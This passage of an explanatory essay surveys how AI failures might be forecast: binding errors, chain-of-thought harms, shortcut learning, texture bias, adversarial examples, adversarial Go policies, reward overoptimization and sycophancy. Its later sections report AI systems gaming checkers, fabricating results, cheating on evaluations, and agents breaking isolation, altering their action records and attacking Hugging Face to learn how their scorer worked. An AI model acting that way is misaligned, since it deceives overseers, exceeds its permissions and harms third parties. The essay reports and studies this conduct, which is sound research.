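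Based on the theory, Budny and colleagues made a more specific prediction that models would count overlapping shapes more accurately if the shapes had different colours, because each shape would then have its own description in the model's text. Accuracy was higher with different colours than with a single colour, which supports the idea that the models were using words to do what people do with attention.

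No one appears to have repeated these experiments on the frontier models of 2026. Budny and colleagues tested large-company models as recent as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, and Haputhanthri and colleagues used open models of at most about 12 billion parameters. The 2026 safety report covered by heise online still lists counting objects as a weakness, but poor counting can have several causes. We therefore don't know whether current frontier models still make binding errors. If they do, the theory predicts fewer errors when a model can crop a picture and examine the pieces separately.

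### When thinking in words makes things worse

The second attempt to predict models' limits from human limits concerned chains of thought. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) collected tasks that people do worse when they think in words. They sorted the tasks into six types, chose one from each, and compared how well models did them with and without a chain of thought.

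| Task | Likely reason why verbal thinking hurts people | Effect of a chain of thought on models |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a string follows the same pattern as earlier ones | The pattern is hard to put into words | Lower accuracy in most models |
| Recognise a face | Words describe faces poorly | Lower accuracy in all six models |
| Learn labels that have exceptions | Explaining favours simple, broad rules | Slower learning |
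| Notice that statements contradict each other | Most people have no training in logic | Generally higher accuracy |
| Judge how far to tilt a glass of water | Words take the place of imagined movement | Little difference |
| Choose between options with many features | Working memory is limited | Higher accuracy |

In the first task, a model was given 15 strings generated by hidden rules and had to judge whether a new string followed the same rules. Each wrong string was a correct one with one letter changed. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. A chain of thought lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 87.5% to 64.4% and Claude 3 Opus's from 70.7% to 62.7%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did not fall.

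The largest gap was between two different models. On a subset of the problems, the reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7%, while GPT-4o without a chain of thought scored 94.0%. The researchers could not switch off o1-preview's reasoning, so some of this 36-point gap may come from other differences between the models. GPT-4o's 23-point drop is better evidence about the effect of chains of thought.

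In the task with exceptions, models needed up to 331% more rounds to learn the labels when they used a chain of thought. A learner who looks for a neat rule will keep getting the exceptions wrong, and people make the same mistake when they have to explain what they see.

The assumption that whatever harms people also harms models would have been right on three tasks and wrong on the other three. Liu and colleagues expect the analogy to hold only when the harm comes from the structure of the task together with a trait that people and models share. People and models both lose detail when they put a face or a complicated pattern into words. Models don't share people's limited working memory, since a list of features stays in their input. They have also learned a great deal of formal logic from text. In the water task, people do better when they imagine tilting the glass, but models probably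 can't do this, so thinking in words doesn't make them worse at the task.

This condition fits all six results. Liu and colleagues write that they anticipated less harm on the last three tasks, but they published their reasons together with the results, so readers can't tell how firmly they had settled the condition beforehand. A stronger test would be to apply the condition to new tasks and publish the predictions before running them.

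The evidence on faces is also less clear than it looks, because the effect in people depends heavily on timing. The review *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a replication in which 22 laboratories found a drop of 16 percentage points when people waited 20 minutes before describing a face from a video, and a much smaller drop when they described it immediately. A model still has the picture available while it writes, which is closer to describing the face immediately. The models' lower accuracy may therefore have a different cause.

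### Do newer reasoning models overthink?

Reasoning models are now common, but no one appears to have rerun the six tasks on the newer ones. Other studies confirm that more reasoning can still hurt. *BrainBench* (2026), a common-sense test of models including Claude Opus 4.6, found that extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker intends. It hurt on some questions about simple physics and on sentences with a tricky logical structure, where further thinking sometimes led the model to change a correct first answer.

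*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) examines reasoning models on questions about what other people believe or want. The models failed more often when they reasoned longer, and did best with a moderate amount of reasoning. Length probably caused some of these failures, because limiting the number of reasoning tokens reduced them, though harder questions may also lead to both longer reasoning and more errors. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer.

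These findings are only loosely related to the forecast. Liu and colleagues predicted which tasks models would do worse on when they think first, using evidence that people do worse on them too. The newer studies show that thinking hurts models' performance on some tasks, but the researchers didn't choose those tasks using evidence about people. People usually benefit from time to think about a physics question, so the *BrainBench* result may be a failure that human psychology would not have predicted.

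### Which human limits carry over

Similar behaviour in people and models is a poor basis for predicting failures. People and vision models both lose count at around five objects, but a developer can't work out from this which pictures will cause trouble or what would help. Campbell and colleagues could predict the effect of triplets, and the benefit of splitting up a picture, because they had a theory of why the limit exists. The theory applies to any system, brain or neural network, that reuses the same features for several objects at once.

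The same constraint may apply to language. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) gave people and language models word analogies in which some words had similar meanings. The similarity made both less accurate and led people to reason step by step.

To use a human limit, a forecaster therefore has to find out what causes it in people, whether the model's design includes the same cause, and whether the model has the remedy that people use. The small open models had the cause of the binding limit but lacked an adequate remedy until researchers trained them to point. When the task was to choose between options with many features, the models didn't have the cause, and the forecast failed.

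Step-by-step processing helps with interference only if each step keeps the information the task needs. A list of coordinates keeps a model's attention on particular objects, but a verbal description of a face loses most of what distinguishes it from similar faces. This would explain why pointing helped with crowded pictures and chains of thought hurt with faces, although no single experiment has compared the two.

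Even a complete list of human limits would not predict model failures whose causes people don't share. For example, adversarial examples are inputs deliberately altered to mislead a network, and they can fool an image classifier with changes a person barely notices.

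## Where do learned systems fail in ways that people do not?

Researchers trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals. It did well on new scans from those hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from others. The network had learned to identify which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token in the image, and it based its answers partly on how common pneumonia was there. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives this as an example of a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data but relies on a cue unrelated to the intended task.

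Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of scans, and 80% of patients have pneumonia at the hospital whose scans contain a token, compared with 10% at the other, whose scans don't. A network that reports pneumonia only when it finds a token will be right on 85% of the scans without examining the lungs. At a third hospital, which uses the same tokens but where 10% of patients have pneumonia, the network will be right on only 10% of the scans.

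Ordinary tests miss shortcuts because developers usually set aside a random part of their data for testing, and the shortcut works on that part too. Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on similar pictures, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed. It had learned to classify the objects by position, though their shape or the number of white pixels would have worked equally well in training, because the moons were smaller than the stars.

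Knowing the design would have helped here. A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over a picture, which would have kept it from using this shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues also note that the usual training loss for classifiers tends to make a network stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. A forecaster can therefore list the simple cues that go with each label in the training data, and expect errors wherever one appears without the other. The list will probably be incomplete, because people easily overlook cues they don't use themselves.

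### Shortcuts and evolutionary traps

Mayflies that lay their eggs on roads and windows are following a cue that used to lead them to water. The pneumonia network's mistake has the same parts:

| | Mayflies | Pneumonia network |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | Horizontally polarised light | Metal token |
| Old environment | Places where such light came from water | Hospitals that supplied the training scans |
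| Change | Asphalt and glass | A different hospital |
| Result | The eggs die | Wrong diagnoses |

The cue can be stronger in the new environment. According to *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection*, artificial surfaces can reflect polarised light more strongly than streams do. A trap can also arise without a new object. Lake sturgeon time their spawning by water temperature and the moon, according to *Mismatch in Chronology of Environmental Cues That Initiate Spawning Increases Predation Risk*. A warmer climate can make these cues unreliable, much as the token becomes misleading at a hospital with fewer pneumonia patients.

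However, mayflies inherited their response from ancestors that used it to find water, while the pneumonia network learned its rule from one collection of scans that its developers could still examine. Roads and windows appeared long after the mayflies' response evolved, but the other hospitals already existed when the developers trained the network, so they could have tested it there first.

A mayfly that makes this mistake loses its offspring, so natural selection works against the response, though often too slowly to keep up with changes that people make. *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* adds that an animal cannot learn to avoid some traps, because it makes the choice only once in its life. Nothing comparable happens to a network that misdiagnoses a patient, and a hospital may keep using it until somebody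 notices the errors. The developers can then retrain it on scans from more hospitals, but this may only replace one shortcut with another. Geirhos and colleagues warn that even very large datasets usually contain many shortcuts.

Animals and people take shortcuts too. Researchers discovered that rats in one experiment were finding their way through a maze by smelling the paint, though they had seemed to be using subtle differences in colour. Students who memorise a textbook can do well on a multiple-choice exam without understanding the subject. Networks differ from people mainly in which cues they pick up, and researchers have studied this difference most closely in object recognition.

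### Texture and shape

People recognise objects mainly by their shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether the same is true of four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. They used software to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They made 1,280 of these pictures from originals that all four networks had classified correctly. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and then chose one of 16 categories.

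The researchers counted how often a viewer chose the category of the shape and how often that of the texture, and left out all other answers:

shape bias = shape choices / (shape choices + texture choices)

| Viewer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50 trained on restyled pictures | 81% |

For the last row, the researchers redrew the ImageNet images in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category, and trained a new ResNet-50 on those images. The architecture was the same, so the change in the data must have caused the difference.

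ImageNet gives a network little reason to learn shapes. A network that can only examine patches of 9 by 9 pixels can't make out an object's outline, yet its five best guesses included the right ImageNet label for 70% of pictures, compared with 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50. On pictures restyled to replace their original textures, the restricted network managed only 10%, even after training on such pictures. A forecaster could have identified this problem with the data before testing any network on images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat with elephant skin. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) likewise traced the bias toward texture more to how developers train the networks than to their architecture.

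Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, question whether the bias exists. They object that the texture in the mixed pictures covers the background as well as the object, and that the textures contain pieces of outline. People also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time from ordinary photographs. When they smoothed away texture, a ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy. When they cut the photographs into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. Shuffling preserves the texture within each piece, so a network that relied only on texture should have done much better. The researchers conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, meaning the shapes of an object's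 parts. The smoothing result is weaker evidence, because about half of the texture remained by their measure.

Training again made a large difference. A ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62% of its accuracy on the shuffled photographs, almost as much as the newer ConvNeXtV2, which kept 65%. Some other modern convolutional networks still relied heavily on local shape. The field also mattered, since models for medical images relied more on colour and models for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture.

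Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that people often can't recognise the mixed pictures either, and that shape bias doesn't show how well a network uses each cue. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as one that identifies 80% and 20%. When convolutional networks could choose from all the ImageNet labels, they identified the shape in only 4% of the mixed pictures and the texture in 21%. On a new set of clearer pictures, each with a recognisable shape or texture, they identified 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures. But the shapes and textures came from different categories, which may explain some of the gap between those two scores.

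Researchers still use the older test. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) applies it to networks whose training imitates the development of human sight. All the scores above come from image classifiers, many of them years old, and may not hold for the multimodal models of 2026. The finding that the same architecture can depend on very different cues after different training has held up, so "convolutional networks prefer texture" is too broad to be a useful forecast.

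### Changes that people barely notice

Adversarial examples exploit cues that are harder to find than texture. For example, a classifier may label a slightly altered picture of a school bus as an ostrich. In 2015, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy explained this by the nearly linear way in which networks respond to small changes in their input. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the picture by a weight and adds up the results:

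score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If every number changes by a small amount ε, and each change pushes the score in the same direction, the score moves by

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εnm

where m is the average size of the weights. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If ε and m are both 0.01, the score moves by about 15. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and, with weights of equal size, typically move it by only about 0.04. A classifier can therefore cope well with random noise and still fail on an equally faint change in the worst direction.

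This explains how so many small changes can add up, but not why a network is sensitive to those particular patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the patterns help to classify ordinary pictures. Suppose there are two categories, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and a feature f(x) is any number computed from a picture x. With E for the average over pictures, a feature is

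useful if E[y · f(x)] > 0

robustly useful if E[the lowest value of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

where δ can be any change small enough to be allowed. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary pictures but stops being useful when somebody makes the worst allowed change to each one. Training for accuracy alone rewards every useful feature, robust or not, so a network will learn both kinds.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training picture very slightly so that an existing network put it in a different category, then labelled it with that category. A picture that anyone would call a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

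| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new category chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new category determined by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The last row is the most striking because a network that learned what people see would get almost everything wrong. If every dog in the training set has the label "cat", for example, it would call ordinary dogs cats. The new network must have learned from the faint alterations instead, and what it learned also worked on ordinary pictures.

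The researchers also made a training set that kept mainly the features used by a network that resisted such changes well. Ordinary training on this set produced a fairly resistant network, even with a different architecture. So if a forecaster knows that developers trained a classifier only for accuracy, on data with useful non-robust features, they can expect it to be vulnerable. But they still won't know what those features are, and can't find them by looking at the pictures.

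Some adversarial examples work differently. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some from which a new network learned nothing useful about ordinary pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to the weights of a particular network. Knowing the training data would help little in predicting them.

### How different is human vision?

People may be somewhat sensitive to these changes. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people guessed, well above chance, which label a machine had given to an adversarial picture. But being able to guess the machine's label doesn't mean that people would mislabel the picture themselves.

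In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues adapted many vision models to imitate the first stages of human vision, then made altered pictures that misled them. The alterations also influenced what people reported when they had little time. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues reported in *Nature Communications* in 2023 that subtle image manipulations affect both human and machine perception. People and networks seem to share some sensitivities, but influencing a hurried answer is a much smaller effect than making a classifier mislabel a picture as an ostrich with high confidence.

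Metamers can reveal where a network misses a difference that people notice, unlike adversarial examples, which exploit differences that people barely notice. *MAME* defines metamers as inputs that differ physically but that a system processes as equivalent. If two pictures are metamers for a network but look different to a person, the network has discarded information that the person uses. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) used this method and found that networks and human senses disregard different things.

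In their review of shortcuts, Geirhos and colleagues describe a related failure in which standard networks confidently label a huge variety of pictures "guitar", including some that look to people like abstract patterns, noise or food. A tester who makes only small changes to photographs of guitars would never find these pictures.

### Go programs that lose to weak players

In the board game Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it, called its liberties. KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself, which is called self-play, and it plays far better than any person. It was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers began to study its weaknesses.

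In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. An early version won by getting KataGo to end the game too soon. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained again. The new opponent won 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

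Amateurs could beat this opponent easily. It beat KataGo only because KataGo badly overestimated the safety of large groups of stones that form a ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often dropped just one move before it lost the group. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to exploit the weakness by studying the games, and then beat several top programs without a computer's help.

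Wang and colleagues knew that KataGo must have weaknesses, because perfect play in Go is infeasible. But they expected these weaknesses to be unusually hard to find, and they didn't know about the rings until the opponent they trained had learned to exploit them. Programmers already knew of two related problems. Go programs sometimes misjudged very large groups in unusual positions, and they struggled with long sequences of forced moves that depend on stones across the board. David Wu, KataGo's developer, had reduced both by giving the network extra information from hand-written code.

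Wu later suggested why rings cause trouble. If the network passes information along a group of stones, it may fail to detect when that information has gone all the way round a ring. It could then count the same liberties several times and judge the group to be very safe. Someone could have predicted this from the way the network processes the board, but it would have been one guess among many. Self-play was unlikely to expose the problem, because rings are rare in normal games and two copies of the same program misjudge them in the same way.

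From December 2022, Wu started about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from ring positions. Within months, the old opponent lost every game to KataGo at moderate search settings. After further training, the opponent won 47% of its games against the improved KataGo at a superhuman setting, again by exploiting a ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained a new opponent that won 56% of its games against the KataGo of May 2024, even when KataGo searched very deeply. Another opponent exploited a weakness that had nothing to do with rings. They also trained a copy of KataGo and its opponent in turn for nine rounds. The final program could beat all the earlier opponents, but a new one, trained with less than 5% as much computation, won 81% of its games against it. When the program searched eight times as much, this opponent won only 4%, so retraining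 had made the weakness harder to exploit.

The rings in these games look only slightly different to a person, and someone who has learned to defend one can defend the others. The retrained programs seem to have learned about particular kinds of ring without learning the general rule.

KataGo and the other programs that lost in this way were probably all convolutional networks. Wu had suggested that such a network learns a local method for judging groups that doesn't extend to larger groups. If so, a different architecture might remove the weakness. Tseng and colleagues therefore built a Go program around a vision transformer, which can combine information from all over the board, and trained it only on its own games. It reached the level of top human players but lost 78% of its games to an opponent adapted to it. Even the original opponent, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5%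 of its games against the transformer at a lower search setting.

This rules out convolution as a necessary cause, although a much deeper transformer might still do better. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against itself gains little from exploring unusual positions. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, but have not tested whether a program trained that way would learn to recognise the rings.

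## Can the reward used in training predict how a system will misbehave?

KataGo earned its reward by winning games of Go, which was what its developer wanted. Developers of language models rarely have a reward that matches their aim so closely. No formula can score how helpful or honest an answer is, so they reward a proxy, which is something easier to measure, such as people's approval or the result of an automatic test.

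Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For a learned system, this implies that optimising a proxy should first improve performance on the true goal, because the two are related, and later worsen it, because the optimisation increasingly favours behaviour that scores well on the proxy but poorly on the true goal.

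### How far developers can push a proxy

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their proxy was a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Since human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of answers. They then had a language model write n answers to each question and kept the one a small reward model scored highest. They treated the gold model's score for that answer as its true quality.

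The true score followed the curve

R(d) = d(a − bd)

where d is the square root of the divergence from the starting model, a measure of how much the selection has changed the mix of answers. The constant a describes how fast quality rises at first, and b how strongly the curve bends down. The slope is a − 2bd, so quality peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the true score peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, drops to 1.6 by d = 8 and is back at zero when d = 10.

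When a developer picks the best of n answers, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which grows very slowly with n. Reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers per question. But if b were 0.2, the peak would be at d = 2.5, which would take only about 1,400 answers, so forecasting when quality will fall requires a good estimate of b.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers and then tested it on up to 60,000. This is one of the few real advance predictions in the field. They also found that b fell smoothly as the reward model grew, so a developer could estimate the peak for an untried size. For reinforcement learning, the curve was d(a − b ln d), with different constants, and it peaks at about 37% of the distance at which it returns to zero. Reinforcement learning also moved much further from the starting model for the same improvement, so a safe distance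 for one method doesn't apply to the other.

The rise and fall also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to methods that train a language model directly on people's choices. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the general shape.

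More data helps surprisingly little. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived that the best possible gain in quality is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the allowed divergence, or d². Once K exceeds ln M, further optimisation brings no gain and risks a loss. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation. By this rule, doubling 300,000 comparisons would raise the best possible gain by less than 3%. As in the 2022 study, a large model stood in for the people.

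Random errors in the reward model can't explain why quality falls. Suppose its score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be only 1 point better than average. Half the apparent gain is error, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to distribution shift, because stronger selection picks answers less like those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher after extra length has stopped helping.

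A developer can therefore use the curve to predict that quality will fall, and roughly when. The curve does not show which bad behaviour will appear, because quality could fall in the same way whether answers became too long, too flattering or too confident. Predicting the behaviour requires knowing what else the proxy rewards.

### From approval to flattery

People like to hear that they are right, and someone comparing two answers can't always tell which is true. A model rewarded for people's approval should therefore learn to agree with its users even when they are wrong, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, described this danger in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

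Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when the prediction should hold. In the simplest case, all answers that endorse a user's false claim earn one reward and all corrections earn another. Optimisation then changes the odds of endorsing the claim to

new odds = old odds × e^(βΔ)

where Δ is the extra reward for agreeing and β is the strength of the optimisation. If a model endorses a false claim 20% of the time and βΔ is 1, the figure rises to 40%. If corrections earn more, so that βΔ is −1, it falls to 8%. A model that agrees only 1% of the time rises to just 3%, so a model that is already sure of its facts has little flattery to amplify.

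In practice, rewards vary among flattering answers and among corrections, which makes the effect of strong optimisation harder to predict. Strong optimisation favours the highest-scoring answers, so a few flattering answers with exceptional scores can increase flattery even if corrections score higher on average.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found flattery in all five assistants they tested. When users replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The researchers also analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people chose, though people also tended to prefer truthful answers. For the hardest misconceptions to recognise, the reward model behind Claude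 2 scored a persuasive flattering answer above a helpful correction 45% of the time.

Reinforcement learning against that reward model made Claude 2 more likely to praise work the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But using the reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers from another model reduced two of the three kinds of flattery the researchers measured. The prediction was right about the kind of failure, but whether flattery increased or decreased depended on the method and the starting model.

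A failure at OpenAI in April 2025 fits the prediction better. The company released an update to GPT-4o trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that the ratings and other changes had together weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

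Before the release, OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk, but no test measured flattery. A trial with a small number of users went well, largely because they liked the model. Such a trial can't expose the weakness of an approval reward, since it measures approval too. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them.

Newer evidence casts doubt on approval as the main source of flattery. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters after each stage of training. Before any preference training, the models had reached at least 92% of their later score on three tests of flattery. Preference training raised flattery in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose more in the final stage, from 82% to 94%, when its developers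 added reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Someone looking only for an approval reward would have expected the rise earlier.

These models are small, so the result doesn't rule out a larger effect from a reward like OpenAI's. The demonstrations used before preference training may also pass on flattery, since developers often take them from existing models. Sharma and colleagues noticed that Claude 2 was already flattering when reinforcement learning began, and argued that a reward that strongly discouraged flattery should have removed it. On that view, knowing that a system was trained on approval helps more in predicting that flattery will persist than in explaining where it starts.

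How strongly training rewards agreement also depends on whom the developers ask. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how agreeable the answers in three datasets were. They took the share of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which people chose the less agreeable one.

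| Dataset | Who judged | All claims | False moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid crowdworkers | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | People sampled from five countries | +1.5% | −2.3% |

Agreement is often appropriate, so the last column is more relevant to flattery. A forecast that people reward agreement would be fair for the website's users but wrong for the third group. Flattery also depends on how developers run the finished system. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

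### Tasks that a program can check

Flattery doesn't raise the score when a program checks the answers, but the program may check too little. This leaves room for reward hacking, which means getting a high score in ways its designers did not intend. A score can also encourage bad behaviour even when it marks every answer correctly. Kalai and colleagues showed this for tests that give no credit for "I don't know", which encourage guessing.

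*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) sets up a simple case. A model has to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule. If 1 becomes 12 and 2 becomes 21, the input 121121 should give 122112122112. The checker looks only at the last pair, so it also accepts wrong answers such as 111111111112, which are hacks. The training method compares the rewards of several answers to the same question, and when all of them earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question. Once every answer ends in the right pair, training no longer favours correct answers over hacks. A forecaster could learn from the checker that hacking is possible, but not how often the model will do it.

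Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, measured how often models hack their reward when an honest solution is available. Thirteen models worked on realistic tasks involving data and code, and hacked at rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and pretraining, hacked only 0.6% of the time. Its developers had relied mainly on demonstrations in post-training, whereas R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. This comparison suggests that reinforcement learning encourages hacking, but the two models differ in their whole post-training, so it can't isolate the cause. Forecasting that any model trained by reinforcement learning will hack would also be too crude, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 0%.

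Some of the hacks were easy to foresee. In one task, the agent had to train a small predictive model and report its accuracy, but the checker never opened the model file. R1-Zero read the checker's code, made up plausible figures and submitted an empty file. Anyone reviewing the checker part by part, as in failure mode and effects analysis, could have found this gap. Closing such loopholes cut the overall hacking rate by 88% without reducing success on the tasks. However, models that almost never hacked the standard tasks hacked harder ones more often, so a low hacking rate on easy tasks is weak evidence that a model won't hack difficult ones.

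Researchers can also plant the loopholes themselves, as in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026). *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies this method to 89 coding tasks. Because the designers know each planted loophole, software can detect when an agent uses it, and a forecaster could name the expected hack before any agent starts. Neither method can show how often agents will find loopholes that nobody planted.

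Hacking can make a model's abilities hard to measure. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half of the time. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies the task forbids as cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same standard software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer.

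| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three estimates come from the same runs, but the highest is more than 20 times the lowest. METR considers none of them robust. It also believes the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often models cheat, so knowing how a model was trained would not be enough to predict the rate.

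### When agents guess how they will be scored

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test in which agents had to break into practice software. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied the messages and the agents' chains of thought.

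Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible by mistake. They could pass only by cheating, so a forecaster who knew the tasks were broken could have expected them to try to fool the scorer. Researchers had been studying this situation since at least 2025, when ImpossibleBench introduced a set of programming tasks with tests that no honest solution can pass. Gao and colleagues had also warned in 2022 that their curves might not hold once models could actively manipulate a proxy.

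The attack on Hugging Face is harder to derive from the reward. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce answers that the scorer would accept. But they believed the scorer would also read the record of their actions and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI had not switched on the check the agents were trying to defeat. A forecaster who knew only the real scoring rule would have expected the agents to submit the answers they already had. To predict the attack, the forecaster also needed to know what the agents thought the rule was.

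METR suggests that the training design may explain why the agents put much effort into altering the record of their actions but did little to hide their reasoning, which a scorer reading the full record would also have seen. OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, so the agents may have learned that scorers don't read them. METR is not sure of this explanation, and the agents may instead have relied on a paper describing the test.

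A reward for completing its own task also doesn't predict that an agent will give up its chance of success to help others. Some agents did this, running experiments that could ruin their own attempt but might reveal something useful to the group. METR found a general inclination to help other agents in these agents' chains of thought. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the investigators, calls the incident "a major warning shot".

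Training may have rewarded such cooperation in some way, since OpenAI has described agents using unauthorised message boards during training from May. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose, so nobody outside OpenAI can yet tell whether the training rewards would have been enough to predict it, or whether the agents were continuing a habit from training that no longer improved their own score.

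## Does natural selection show how trained goals go wrong?

A reward can fail because its designers left something out, as when a checker reads only the last two digits of an answer. Some AI safety researchers expect failures even when the reward is exactly right. A system trained to score well may end up pursuing something that merely accompanied high scores in training, and keep pursuing it when it no longer leads to high scores. Their best-known evidence is that natural selection favoured the people who left the most descendants, yet humans invented contraception to avoid having children.

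### The argument from human evolution

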